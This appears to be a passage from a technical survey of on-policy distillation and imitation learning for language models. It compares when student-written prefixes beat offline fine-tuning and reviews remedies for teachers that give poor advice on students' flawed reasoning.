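|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.1% |
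| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 32.8% |

A teacher from the same model family as the student, and more than four times its size, added only 2.1 points. So neither size nor a shared model family is enough to make a teacher useful. But the experiment had no SFT students, so it can't show whether students learn more from either teacher through interaction than through SFT.

The same experiment offers weaker support for the alignment condition. Zhang and colleagues pooled 162 checkpoints from all the runs and estimated the bound (ε + δ)/α for each teacher. The bound was smaller for Skywork at every ε. The estimate uses the checkpoints' measured accuracy, so a developer couldn't compute it before training. It may also be close to circular, because checkpoints trained on a teacher probably score well under that teacher, and the ones trained on Skywork were more accurate.

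### A cost that interaction doesn't remove

Misspecification also has a cost that does grow with length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close a learner can get to its teacher compared with the best model in its class. They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance D² over whole rollouts and look for guarantees of the form

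D² of the learned model ≤ factor × D² of the best model + sampling error

With the ordinary log loss, the factor is at least proportional to H. It can be infinite if some models in the class give zero probability to text the teacher writes. If H = 1,000 and the best model has D² = 0.0005, a factor of H allows the learned model's D² to be as high as 0.5, out of a maximum of 2.

Rohatgi and colleagues then prove that every objective that sums a separate loss for each token has a factor of at least order H. This includes the objectives of online imitation algorithms, so having the student write the prefixes doesn't avoid the factor.

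An offline method can, in principle, reduce the factor to a constant. The ρ-estimator, a technique from statistics, does this by comparing candidate models over whole sequences. But it has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation together, which is impractical for large models. Even for a simple family of sequence models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to about H/K for any fixed K.

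Offline data already contain enough information to find the student closest to the teacher, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that interaction must help in some other way. It may help find a student with a high reward. Their lower bound is consistent with this, because it concerns reward directly.

### When the teacher makes random slips

The student may also be able to represent a good policy that the teacher follows imperfectly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a teacher that follows a good policy at each step with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The student's goal is to match the good policy and so outperform the teacher. The offline bound of Foster and colleagues would still apply if the student only had to match the noisy teacher and could represent the noise.

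Suppose η = 0.05 and a solution has 100 steps, where any slip makes the rest useless. The teacher's own errors compound, so only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of its rollouts are still on track at the end. An offline student therefore sees about one useful example of the last step per 170 rollouts. An interactive student that has learned the earlier steps can reach the last step and ask the teacher what to do there. The teacher's answer is right at least 95% of the time, so a few visits are enough to learn the step.

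Sriraman and colleagues first assume that the learner knows the noise rate and the noise distribution. The learner can fit a noisy version of its own policy to the noisy teacher, and the theorem bounds the distance between the two clean policies. If the good policy always picks the same action in a given state, the bound is, up to a constant, the distance between the noisy policies multiplied by the following factors.

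| Steps | Offline, η = 0.001 | Offline, η = 0.05 | Interactive, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 187 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2 × 10^22 | 1.1 |

The offline factor is (1 − η)^−(H+2), and the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to it. The interactive factor is (1 − η)^−2, because the student is compared with the teacher on prefixes the student wrote, which don't contain the teacher's slips. Noise does little harm offline while ηH, the average number of slips per rollout, is below about 1. Above that, the number of rollouts needed offline grows exponentially.

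The interactive learner also has to make the noisy distance small, and how many rounds this takes depends on the setting. The paper's algorithm, NAIL, runs a weighted mixture of candidate policies, asks the noisy teacher for an action at every state, and gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the answers well. To bring D² down to a target ε, it needs a number of rounds proportional to

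H² ln|Π| / ( ε² (1 − η)² )

In the general case, the lower bound for interactive learners grows in proportion to ηH, so some dependence on length is unavoidable. But if the good policy is deterministic, the number of rounds that a variant of NAIL needs doesn't depend on H, even when the noise is unknown. This variant requires only that slips are not too frequent and that the noise doesn't concentrate on one wrong action.

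The exponential growth is a worst case that requires slips to spoil everything after them. When a reasoning model corrects a slip by writing "wait, that should be 42", its rollouts still contain many good examples of later steps. Developers can also often remove noise in simpler ways. They can sample the teacher at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or always take its most probable token. They can also discard rollouts with wrong answers, though in the example above this would leave very few.

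### Experiments with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks. Their practical version of NAIL uses gradient descent instead of weighted candidates. Its main difference from OPD is that the student generates rollouts by always taking its most probable token instead of sampling. The student still learns to match the teacher's distribution at each prefix. They tested forward-KL and reverse-KL versions of both methods.

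In the first task, a one-layer transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes down every running total. The noisy teacher replaces each total with a random digit with probability η = 0.2. After the teacher's first wrong total, all its later answers are random. 0.3% of its rollouts are entirely correct. At η = 0.05, the share would be 26%.

With a clean teacher, SFT learned fastest. At η = 0.2, SFT and both versions of OPD learned nothing from 3 million rollouts, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. When the length varied from 3 to 31 numbers and η from 0 to 0.2, NAIL was stable in nearly every setting, while SFT got worse as rollouts became longer and noisier. In some intermediate settings, however, a little noise helped SFT, perhaps because it exposed the student to some unusual prefixes.

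NAIL succeeded, but the usual form of on-policy distillation (OPD) did no better than SFT at η = 0.2, even though the paper's title credits on-policy distillation with handling noisy feedback. This is partly because of how the experiment models noise. Once a student's own prefix contains a wrong total, the teacher answers at random, even when η = 0. The student therefore gets no help with recovering, and a single sampled error spoils the feedback on the rest of the rollout. The forward-KL version of OPD stayed near chance even with the clean teacher. A teacher that could still give the right next total after an error might have made sampled rollouts much more useful.

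NAIL's student still solved the noisy task when it sampled at low temperatures, but higher temperatures hurt both versions.

The second task is GSM8K. The teacher was the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the student was a 270-million-parameter model from the same family, which scored 9.1% before training. The teacher scored 59.9% at temperature 1. The researchers made it noisy by raising the temperature to 4, where it scored 0% and often wrote random characters.

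With the temperature-1 teacher, every interactive method clearly beat SFT, and the two forward-KL versions reached about 40%. With the temperature-4 teacher, SFT and OPD stayed at zero, while NAIL made some progress. The main text reports this progress only for NAIL's reverse-KL version, but in the appendix both versions beat the student's starting score.

A student can learn something even from a teacher that scores zero, but developers would have no reason to sample a teacher this way, so the temperature-1 result is more relevant. It has two possible causes. The student is about a quarter of the teacher's size and probably can't represent the teacher's policy. The offline data were also poor, since they were the teacher's unfiltered rollouts on the training problems, and only 54% of those reached the right answer.

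### Does on-policy distillation help when the architectures match?

Sriraman and colleagues claim that OPD beats SFT even when an RL-trained teacher has the same architecture as its student. Misspecification can't explain such a gain, so their theory explains it by noise. But Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of pairing on three tasks and found no gain.

The claim rests on earlier work that Sriraman and colleagues cite, and their own experiments don't support it. Their GSM8K models differ in size. In the addition task, where the architectures match and the teacher is clean, SFT learned fastest, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues.

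Both papers could still be right about when interaction helps, because a shared architecture doesn't guarantee a noiseless teacher. If the teachers in the three tasks rarely made harmful slips, the noise theory also predicts no gain there. One detail of the Countdown experiment suggests they rarely did. The SFT student learned from rollouts sampled at temperature 1 with no filtering of unlikely tokens, whereas the tests sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. The student therefore matched a cleaner version of its teacher than the one it had learned from, which suggests that ordinary sampling noise didn't make SFT worse, at least in answers of up to 1,024 tokens.

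Researchers could settle more of the disagreement by using the same models as Zhang and colleagues and raising only the temperature at which the teacher produces training data and scores. If an advantage for student-written prefixes then appears and grows with answer length, noise is the likely cause, because the student's ability to represent the clean teacher hasn't changed.

### When copying is harder than doing well

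A teacher may also behave in complicated ways that hardly affect its reward. Foster and colleagues prove that interaction helps greatly in some two-decision problems with such a teacher, even though the student can represent the teacher exactly.

For example, a programmer might first choose a file layout for a new project and then write import statements to suit it. Many layouts would work, but the programmer picks one by an intricate and partly random convention. An offline student sees only imports that fit the programmer's own layouts, so it has to learn the convention to stay within what it has seen. An interactive student can choose a layout that doesn't follow the convention and ask the programmer which imports would make it work, so it never needs to learn the convention.

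In the formal version, N measures the complexity of the first decision, and ln|Π| grows in proportion to it. Any offline learner that must choose a policy from the class needs a number of rollouts proportional to N to do well, whereas DAgger matches the expert's reward after a number of rollouts that doesn't depend on N. Foster and colleagues call the construction somewhat contrived, and it requires a second step at which any first choice can still turn out well.

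They give a similar example for value labels, in which AggreVaTe succeeds quickly but neither DAgger nor an offline learner with value labels on the expert's rollouts can. In a third example, one state reveals which of two policies the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits this state identifies the policy almost at once, while DAgger gains nothing because it doesn't explore on purpose.

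Viano and colleagues develop the idea into a general theory. The learner needs a class of candidate value functions that contains the expert's. Here Q(s, a) is now the expected reward for taking action a in state s and then following the expert. Representing this value function can be much easier than representing the expert's policy. If an expert has two equally good actions in each of 1,000 states and chooses between them by some arbitrary rule, there are 2^1000 possible policies, but they all have the same value function.

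Like forward training, their algorithm OVI learns a separate policy for each step of the rollout. For step h, it proceeds as follows.

1. Run the policy already learned for the earlier steps, collect the states it reaches at step h, and ask the expert for an action in each.
2. Start with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.
3. Find the candidate value function that makes the expert's actions look best compared with the current policy's.
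4. Shift the policy towards actions that this function rates highly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and use the average of the resulting policies for step h.

The performance difference lemma gives the learner's total loss in terms of the expert's true value function. That function is one of the candidates, so a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate also does so under the true one.

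To get within ε of the expert's reward, OVI needs at most on the order of

H⁵ R⁴ ln(A) ln(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴

expert labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and |𝒬| the number of candidate value functions. The complexity of the expert's policy doesn't appear. But for 10 decisions, 100 actions, a million candidates, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 77 billion labels. A variant that reuses labels brings this down to about 1.7 million, though it still needs as many learner rollouts as before.

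Interaction is essential to this result. Viano and colleagues construct problems with two decisions and only two candidate value functions, in which any offline learner needs a number of rollouts proportional to the number of states divided by ε. In a smaller example, two first actions have equal value, but the expert always takes the same one. A learner that chooses by value alone takes the other action half the time and reaches a state that never appears in the expert's rollouts. The best action there depends on which value function is correct, and the learner guesses wrong half the time. It therefore loses a quarter of the reward however much offline data it has, but asking the expert once in that state would show it the right action. Plain copying would also succeed in this small problem, but it needs many rollouts when there are many starting states to memorise.

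Knowing the reward does not replace knowing the value function. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner with the exact reward function and access to the expert may still have to learn about each state separately, because the reward identifies good states but not the actions that lead to them. This result doesn't carry over to plain text generation, where the effect of adding a token is already known. The difficulty there is searching all possible answers for one with a high reward. OVI would let the student choose one token at a time instead, but the student would need a network that predicts the teacher's chance of success from any prefix.

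The experiments so far are small. In the control tasks described earlier, DAgger and offline imitation also did well when the student's network was as wide as the expert's. On a separate synthetic problem, OVI reached the expert's reward faster than DAgger even though the total variation distance between its rollouts and the expert's never fell. Viano and colleagues leave language models to future work.

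Their theorem also doesn't directly explain why OPD works, because OPD trains the model to copy even the arbitrary choices that a value-based learner can ignore. Foster and colleagues' two-step example is closer to OPD, since DAgger succeeds there with ordinary action labels.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about when student-written prefixes should beat offline training.

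| Explanation | The advantage should grow with | It should disappear when |
|---|---|---|
| The student can't represent the teacher | the difference in ability between the two models | the student can represent the teacher |
| The teacher is noisy | the number of slips per rollout | the offline rollouts contain no slips |
| Copying is harder than doing well | the number of equally good ways to do the task | the student has enough rollouts to learn the teacher's choices |

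Noise should matter little in very short answers, but the other two effects can appear with only one or two decisions. If noise is the problem, an interactive student can also outperform the teacher's own sampled rollouts. If copying is the problem, the student's accuracy should reach the teacher's while its KL from the teacher is still high. A student that can't represent its teacher would also have a high KL, so a high KL alone isn't conclusive. More teacher rollouts would help to separate these cases. With enough of them, SFT should close the gap for a student that can represent the teacher, but it may never do so for one that can't.

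The experiments with matching teachers don't favour any of the three explanations, because all three predict that SFT should do as well as OPD, as it did. A student that starts from the same base model as its teacher can represent the teacher's policy and already shares many of its arbitrary choices, and the teachers in these experiments seem to have made few harmful slips.

The GSM8K experiment of Sriraman and colleagues would be a good test case, because interaction clearly helped there with an ordinary teacher. Researchers could repeat it with two students, the 270-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter model that starts from the teacher's base model. Each student would train once on teacher rollouts sampled at temperature 1 and once on rollouts that always use the teacher's most probable next token. If the advantage of interaction disappears with the larger student, the cause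 is probably misspecification, and if it disappears with the most-probable-token rollouts, the cause is probably noise. Giving the offline students the teacher's full distribution at each prefix would also show how much of the advantage comes from seeing probabilities instead of sampled text.

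## Can the teacher correct a rollout that has already gone wrong?

DAgger needs an expert who answers well even in states the expert would never have entered. A person can usually steer a drifting kart back onto the track, but a rollout full of the student's mistakes may be as unfamiliar to a teacher model as the teacher's solutions are to the student. OPD removes the student's covariate shift partly by giving the teacher inputs unlike the text it would write itself.

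Jiang and colleagues call this problem prefix failure. A prefix has failed if it contains an error that contradicts the correct solution, and no continuation can reach that solution without retracting or contradicting something already written. A model can still recover by writing "wait" and going back. The question is whether training on the teacher's scores teaches the student to do that.

### A wrong line of algebra

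Suppose a student model has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The correct first step is 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, which gives x = 17. The student doesn't multiply the 4 by 3 and writes "3x − 4 = 2x + 5". It will probably arrive at x = 9 if its next word is "So", but it may find the mistake if its next word is "Wait".

The teacher gives both words substantial probability, because "So" fits the text so far and "Wait" fits the mathematics. Jiang and colleagues describe its distribution as a mixture with two modes. For example, the teacher might give "So" 60% and "Wait" 40%, while the student gives them 99% and 1%. *Pass the Baton* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that looks similar. At one point in a student's rollout, the teacher gave "But" a probability of 74.4%, while the student preferred "So", at 50.6%.

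In the algebra example, forward KL is 1.18 nats. The "Wait" term contributes 1.48 and the "So" term −0.30. Jiang and colleagues argue that forward KL forces the student towards a word it almost never writes here, which can destabilise training. Reverse KL is 0.46 nats, nearly all from "So", and they argue that the teacher's correction has little influence under reverse KL.

Both forward and reverse KL make "Wait" more likely, but the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.39 under forward KL and 0.04 under reverse KL, about nine times smaller.

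A student that matched this teacher perfectly would still continue the mistake 60% of the time. The teacher's signal can be worse at later tokens. After "So x =", the teacher may strongly favour 9, because 9 correctly solves the mistaken equation. If the teacher gives 9 a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.80, the token's score is +0.17, and training makes the wrong answer more likely.

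### Why does the repair get no training?

To learn the repair, the student needs a target for each step of it. But in OPD, the teacher scores a rollout the student has already finished, so every prefix after the error follows the wrong derivation. If the teacher keeps preferring "Wait", the targets the student needs and the targets it gets look like this, with several tokens grouped into one step.

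| Step | Lesson the repair needs | Lesson from the frozen rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | after "3x − 4 = 2x + 5", write "Wait" | after "3x − 4 = 2x + 5", write "Wait" |
| 2 | after "Wait", write "3 times 4 is 12" | after "So", write "Wait" |
| 3 | after "3 times 4 is 12", write "3x − 12 = 2x + 5" | after "So x = 9", write "Wait" |

Only the first lesson is the same, and reweighting or clipping the scores can't supply the others because the rollout never reaches the prefixes where they apply. The usual per-token update also drops later log-ratios, so "Wait" gets no credit for the repair it makes possible.

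But this describes a single rollout, and OPD collects new ones after every update. Once the student itself sometimes writes "Wait", the teacher can score what comes next. Jiang and colleagues accept that learning to write "Wait" can trigger self-correction, but say that the student's ability limits how well it completes the correction.

Xu and colleagues measured how much the word alone helps. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student solve 128 mathematics problems without any training. At certain points the teacher inserted one word, such as "Wait" or "But", and the student carried on. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.0%, although the teacher wrote only 0.35% of the tokens. When the teacher also wrote the next three paragraphs, accuracy reached 42.0%. The student could therefore complete some repairs itself after the inserted word, but many others needed the teacher to write more.

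### How reliable are teachers on student prefixes?

Researchers usually test this by cutting off a student's rollout at some point and letting the teacher finish it. *O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. Working alone, the teacher solved 85.8% of the problems and the student 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part of the rollout grew longer. When the student instead finished rollouts that the teacher had started, its accuracy rose with the length of the teacher's part.

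Some decline in the teacher's accuracy is unavoidable. A teacher given a complete answer inherits the student's result unless it retracts something, so its accuracy must end up near the student's 73.8%. How early the accuracy declines is therefore more informative than whether it does.

*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for two pairs of models on five sets of contest problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

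| Teacher | Alone | After 25% of the student's rollout | After 50% | After 75% | After 90% | Student alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0% | 32.8% | 28.9% | 24.8% | 22.4% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.6% | 40.3% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% | 29.6% |

The last column is a good baseline because a student that continues its own prefix is drawing another sample from itself, though only approximately, since the position of the cut depends on the length of the finished rollout. Qwen3-4B leads its student by 48.5 points when it works alone but by only 9.9 points when it continues from 90% of a student's rollout. The other teacher's lead shrinks from 17.1 to 6.9 points.

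Zhang and colleagues point out that they did not test teachers on the teachers' own prefixes, so prefix length might explain the decline. But the resampling argument also applies to the teacher, so Qwen3-4B should score about 61% when it continues its own rollouts, wherever they are cut. The decline must therefore come from the student's text, through either its errors or a style unlike the teacher's. Style may matter more in the first pair, whose student is a base model with no later training. Both models in the second pair were trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the teacher's score in that pair falls much less.

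*SCOPE* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked only at rollouts with wrong final answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter student made four attempts at each of 2,000 problems, and the researchers sorted the failures by perplexity under a 7-billion-parameter teacher, Skywork-OR1-7B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a high value means that the teacher assigned the text low probability. The researchers cut each rollout at four points and had the teacher complete it four times from each point.

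| Share of the wrong rollout kept | Recovery, least surprising quarter | Recovery, most surprising quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.9% | 45.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 40.2% |
| 60% | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 28.6% |

The teacher still reaches a fair number of correct answers even in the worst cell, but a prefix from a wrong rollout doesn't necessarily contain a mistake. Many students probably went wrong after the 20% mark, which left the teacher nothing to correct. The gap between the quarters could also reflect difficulty, because harder problems may produce both more surprising text and fewer correct completions. The teacher's own accuracy on each quarter's problems would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of surprising text.

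Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared how well a teacher continued right and wrong rollouts. The teacher was the same Qwen3 network as the student, with a reference solution added to its prompt. When it continued wrong rollouts, its accuracy fell markedly as the prefix grew, even though it could read the solution. When it continued right ones, its accuracy stayed level or rose. Problem difficulty can explain why accuracy is lower overall on wrong rollouts, but it can't easily explain why accuracy falls along the rollout only for those.

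Completion accuracy is still an indirect measure of the advice OPD uses. A teacher that follows the wrong equation for three lines and then notices the mistake counts as recovering, even though its scores on those three lines supported the error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correct completion doesn't show that each token's probabilities are good targets.

### What happens when the student trains only on hard problems?

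If teachers give poor advice on failed prefixes, OPD should work badly on problems that the student usually gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting or Continuing?*, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and mainly Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They selected 1,034 hard problems from 8,000 candidates, trained on 904 of them, and tested most of the students on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

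Accuracy fell in all eight reported configurations. Five form the main comparison. Two of those five train only a soft prefix (adjustable vectors placed before the prompt) and leave the network's weights unchanged.

| What the training changed | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prefix, loss taken from self-distillation | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Soft prefix, OPD | 26.7% | 20.0% |
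| All weights, forward KL | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| All weights, reverse KL | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| All weights, reverse KL in a standard library, mean of three runs | 42.2% | 33.3% |

Meanwhile, the KL between student and teacher kept falling during training, as one would expect if the student were learning to solve wrong equations the way its teacher does.

Yang and colleagues checked that their code worked by using the standard library on an easier task. They trained a student with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, and the student's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 test problems. The student solved 196 problems it had missed before training and missed 135 it had solved, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

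The evidence for harm on hard problems is much weaker. Each problem on a 30-problem test counts for 3.3 points, and a score near 40% has a standard error of about 9 points. The untrained student scored between 26.7% and 46.7% in different runs. The three runs with the standard library changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. Two of the fully trained students were retested on AIME 2025, and each solved one more problem than the untrained student.

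Yang and colleagues therefore rely on the direction of the changes. If increases and decreases were equally likely and independent, the probability that all eight results would point the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or 0.8%. But the main configurations all use the same 30 problems and the same student, so the results aren't independent. Two of the eight also aren't OPD, since one uses RL without a teacher and the other imitates reference solutions. The same calculation for the remaining six gives 3.1%.

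The hard problems also included some that the student could already solve, because the selection took any problem that it solved at most 75% of the time. The successful control changed the student, teacher, training problems and test together, so it can't show that failed prefixes caused the difference. A better control would train the same student on 904 problems drawn at random from the original 8,000 and use a much larger test.

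The study is reasonable evidence that a falling KL doesn't guarantee rising accuracy, but it doesn't establish that OPD generally harms students on problems they find hard.

### Could a fixed set of corrections teach the repair?

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows why a simple remedy, training offline on many mistakes paired with their repairs, can fail. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each mathematics problem and was then told to correct any error in its answer. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

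The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its wrong answers paired with correct ones. Accuracy now rose between attempts, from 52.4% to 54.2%. Most of the improvement came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did this fell from 15.8% to 3.6%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%.

A second test showed covariate shift in the corrections. As fine-tuning went on, the model got better at repairing first attempts written by its original version, including on new problems, but substantially worse at repairing the ones it now wrote itself.

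Their method, SCoRe, uses RL on the model's current attempts. The first stage improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. On MATH, the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second was 15.6 points higher with SCoRe than with the base model. Later OPD methods also start from the current student's mistakes, but they use a teacher to supply or improve the corrections.

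### Rewriting, takeover and cutting off

Three of these methods change which text the student trains on. In the algebra example, the results might be as follows.

| Remedy | What the student trains on |
|---|---|
| Rewriting | "3x − 12 = 2x + 5, so x = 17" |
| Takeover | "3x − 4 = 2x + 5. Wait, 3 times 4 is 12, so 3x − 12 = 2x + 5" |
| Cutting off | the start of the student's own rollout, possibly including the error |

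In trajectory-refined distillation, the rewriting method of Jiang and colleagues, the teacher reads the student's rollout and writes an improved version. The student then learns to match the teacher's distribution along the improved version, using forward KL. This gives the student a complete correct derivation close to its own attempt. The method probably teaches the student more about avoiding the error than about recovering from it, because the improved version may no longer contain the error.

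It is also unclear how far the rewritten text is still the student's own. Jiang and colleagues require the student to give the rewritten text a nonzero probability, but a softmax model gives every possible text some probability, so the condition excludes nothing. In practice, only the request to revise the student's attempt keeps the new version close to it.

With Qwen3-8B as teacher, rewriting raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average on five mathematics benchmarks to 37.9%, compared with 35.8% for OPD and 37.1% for RL with a similar compute budget. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 26.9%, compared with 25.3% for OPD. The advantage over OPD grew when the 4B student could make many attempts. On AMOBench, a set of very hard contest problems, it solved 53.8% of them at least once in 128 attempts after rewriting, compared with 46.7% after OPD.

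Xu and colleagues let the teacher take over during the student's rollout, an approach that earlier helped train software agents. The teacher takes over if its most probable next token is a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Actually" and no such word is among the student's top five. It writes that word and three more paragraphs, and then the student continues. The rollout ends after a second takeover. The student trains on the whole text, which includes both its error and the teacher's repair. The method doesn't need an answer key.

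Later takeovers seem to work less well. In the test on 128 problems, accuracy fell from 42.0% to 34.0% and then 29.5% as the teacher skipped more of the suitable points before stepping in. Xu and colleagues explain that a long wrong prefix leads the teacher to continue in the same wrong direction. But skipping points probably also meant fewer takeovers, which could account for part of the drop.

The third remedy is to ignore the part of the rollout where the teacher's supervision is worst. Zu and colleagues train only on the first 20% of each rollout's tokens. This did better than training on the whole rollout, while training on only the last 20% did worse. Their complete method, which also changes the divergence, beat OPD by 1.9 to 5.3 points on average with three pairs of models. In their ablation, the new divergence contributed more than the cut-off.

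Training on early tokens could work well even if the teacher's advice on later tokens is sound. Zu and colleagues found that student and teacher disagree most near the start, so early tokens may contain more to learn. Training on them also brought the two models closer together on later tokens that received no training.

Wang and colleagues cut wrong rollouts short, after 100 tokens in their main experiment, and keep correct ones whole. Cutting every rollout at the same point gave worse results, which suggests that the teacher's scores on late tokens are useful when the rollout is correct. Zheng and colleagues keep all the tokens but give less weight to wrong rollouts to which the teacher assigns low probability. Their method averaged 55.2%, compared with 52.3% for OPD, but it trained on eight rollouts per problem at each step, while the OPD baseline trained on one.

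Xu and colleagues compared all three remedies using the same teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and the same training problems. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| OPD | 28.0% | 41.2% |
| Rewriting | 18.1% | 30.7% |
| Cutting off after 4,096 tokens | 30.4% | 45.5% |
| Takeover | 31.0% | 47.0% |

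Rewriting did far worse than OPD in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which contradicts the results of Jiang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues found that the rewritten solutions often read like edited documents instead of someone working through a problem. The two studies also differed in their teachers and training problems, and Xu and colleagues ran their students without Qwen3's long reasoning mode. The result suggests that how well rewriting works depends heavily on how naturally the teacher revises.

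A simple cut-off achieved about three quarters of takeover's gain over OPD, but the teacher's repairs also seem to help. In a separate comparison with the 1.7B student, ending the rollout at the first takeover point gave 43.5%, and letting the teacher write its paragraphs before ending it gave 46.3%. All these figures come from the paper that introduced the takeover method, which reports each method's best checkpoint.

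### Adapting the teacher to the student

Zhang and colleagues leave the student's rollouts alone and train the teacher to handle them.

1. The student writes rollouts, and the researchers cut each one at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
2. The teacher continues from the cut and receives a reward if the final answer is correct. RL updates only the teacher's handling of its own continuation, so it doesn't learn to imitate the student.
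3. The researchers freeze the teacher and run ordinary OPD.

After this training, Qwen3-4B solved 47.7% of problems when it started from the first 90% of a student's rollout, up from 22.4%. The prefixes were the same both times, so more than half of the earlier drop in accuracy, compared with working alone, happened because the teacher hadn't learned to recover from them, not because they were beyond repair.

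The adapted teacher became worse at solving problems alone, falling from 61.0% to 54.4%, yet its student improved.

| Teacher | Student with the original teacher | Student with a teacher given extra RL on whole problems | Student with a teacher adapted to student prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 32.0% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.2% |

The middle column controls for the extra training, because that teacher received the same number of RL updates. In the first row, nearly all the gain depends on starting from student prefixes. In the second, ordinary RL alone produces most of the gain, and the remaining 0.9 points could be noise, since each result comes from a single training run. A third pair gained only 0.8 points over OPD.

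This is the most direct way to meet DAgger's requirement for an expert who can answer in the learner's states. It also takes a lot of compute, because the teacher needs its own RL run and the student's prefixes change as it learns. A second round with fresh prefixes raised the first student to 36.6%, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether longer OPD with the same compute would have worked as well.

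A developer can run the completion test before distillation, even without adapting the teacher. If the teacher barely beats the student when both continue from the student's own prefixes, its high score on whole problems is weak evidence of how much it can teach. The second pair fits this pattern, as OPD with the original teacher improved that student by only 0.6 points, from 29.6% to 30.2%.

### What does it cost to show the teacher the solution?

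In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher is the student's own network with the reference solution in its prompt. In the algebra example, having "x = 17" in the prompt should make the teacher give "Wait" a much higher probability after the wrong line. This method doesn't need a larger model, and the teacher's predictions can draw on information that the student lacks.

The solution doesn't always help, though. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B full worked solutions to 57 problems it had never solved in their tests, and it still answered only 17.5% of them correctly. On 13 problems it sometimes solved, but less than half the time, its accuracy rose from 25% to 75%.

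The larger difficulty is that the teacher's advice may depend on facts the student can't see. Suppose the problem asks for a positive whole number n for which n² + n + 41 isn't prime. The solution in the teacher's prompt uses n = 40, which gives 41 × 41. The teacher may then strongly favour "Try n = 40" as an opening line, though nothing written so far explains why 40 is better than 12. The student could work out the reason, but training on that line teaches it to state the number before doing so.

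Across many such problems, the student can learn only the average of the teacher's distributions. If ten openings are equally likely given the student's context, and in each problem the teacher puts all its probability on one of them, the best student gives each opening 10%. Forward KL at that token then stays at ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however long training continues. This happens because the setup breaks DAgger's assumption that the learner has the information the expert uses to decide.

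The teacher can also correct an answer without correcting the reasoning. After "3x − 4 = 2x + 5, so x =", a teacher that has been given the solution may favour 17. That is the right answer to the original problem, but the equation gives 9, so training the student to write 17 here teaches it to ignore its own derivation.

Despite these problems, OPSD can improve performance on the kind of task it trains. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average score on three mathematics contests at every model size. But scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell sharply after the same training.

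| Model | Mathematics before | Mathematics after OPSD | Programming before | Programming after OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 42.3% | 32.8% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 62.6% | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.7% | 63.7% | 53.5% | 45.5% |

Cutting off wrong rollouts and choosing the KL direction by outcome reduced the programming losses to 8.2, 6.2 and 1.0 points. Poor advice late in wrong rollouts may therefore have caused part of the losses. But any training on mathematics alone might make a model worse at programming. Wang and colleagues don't report programming scores for students trained on the same problems with RL or by a teacher that wasn't given the solution. Those scores would show how much of the loss comes from advice based on hidden facts.

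## What does expert relabeling cost?

Relabeling requires four kinds of work: producing the labels, reading what is needed before each one, running the expert if it is a model, and running any environment the student acts in. Papers usually count only one or two of these, so a method can look efficient by one count and inefficient by another. A model teacher can score thousands of tokens in seconds, while a person may need several minutes to work out what an agent has done before correcting its next command.

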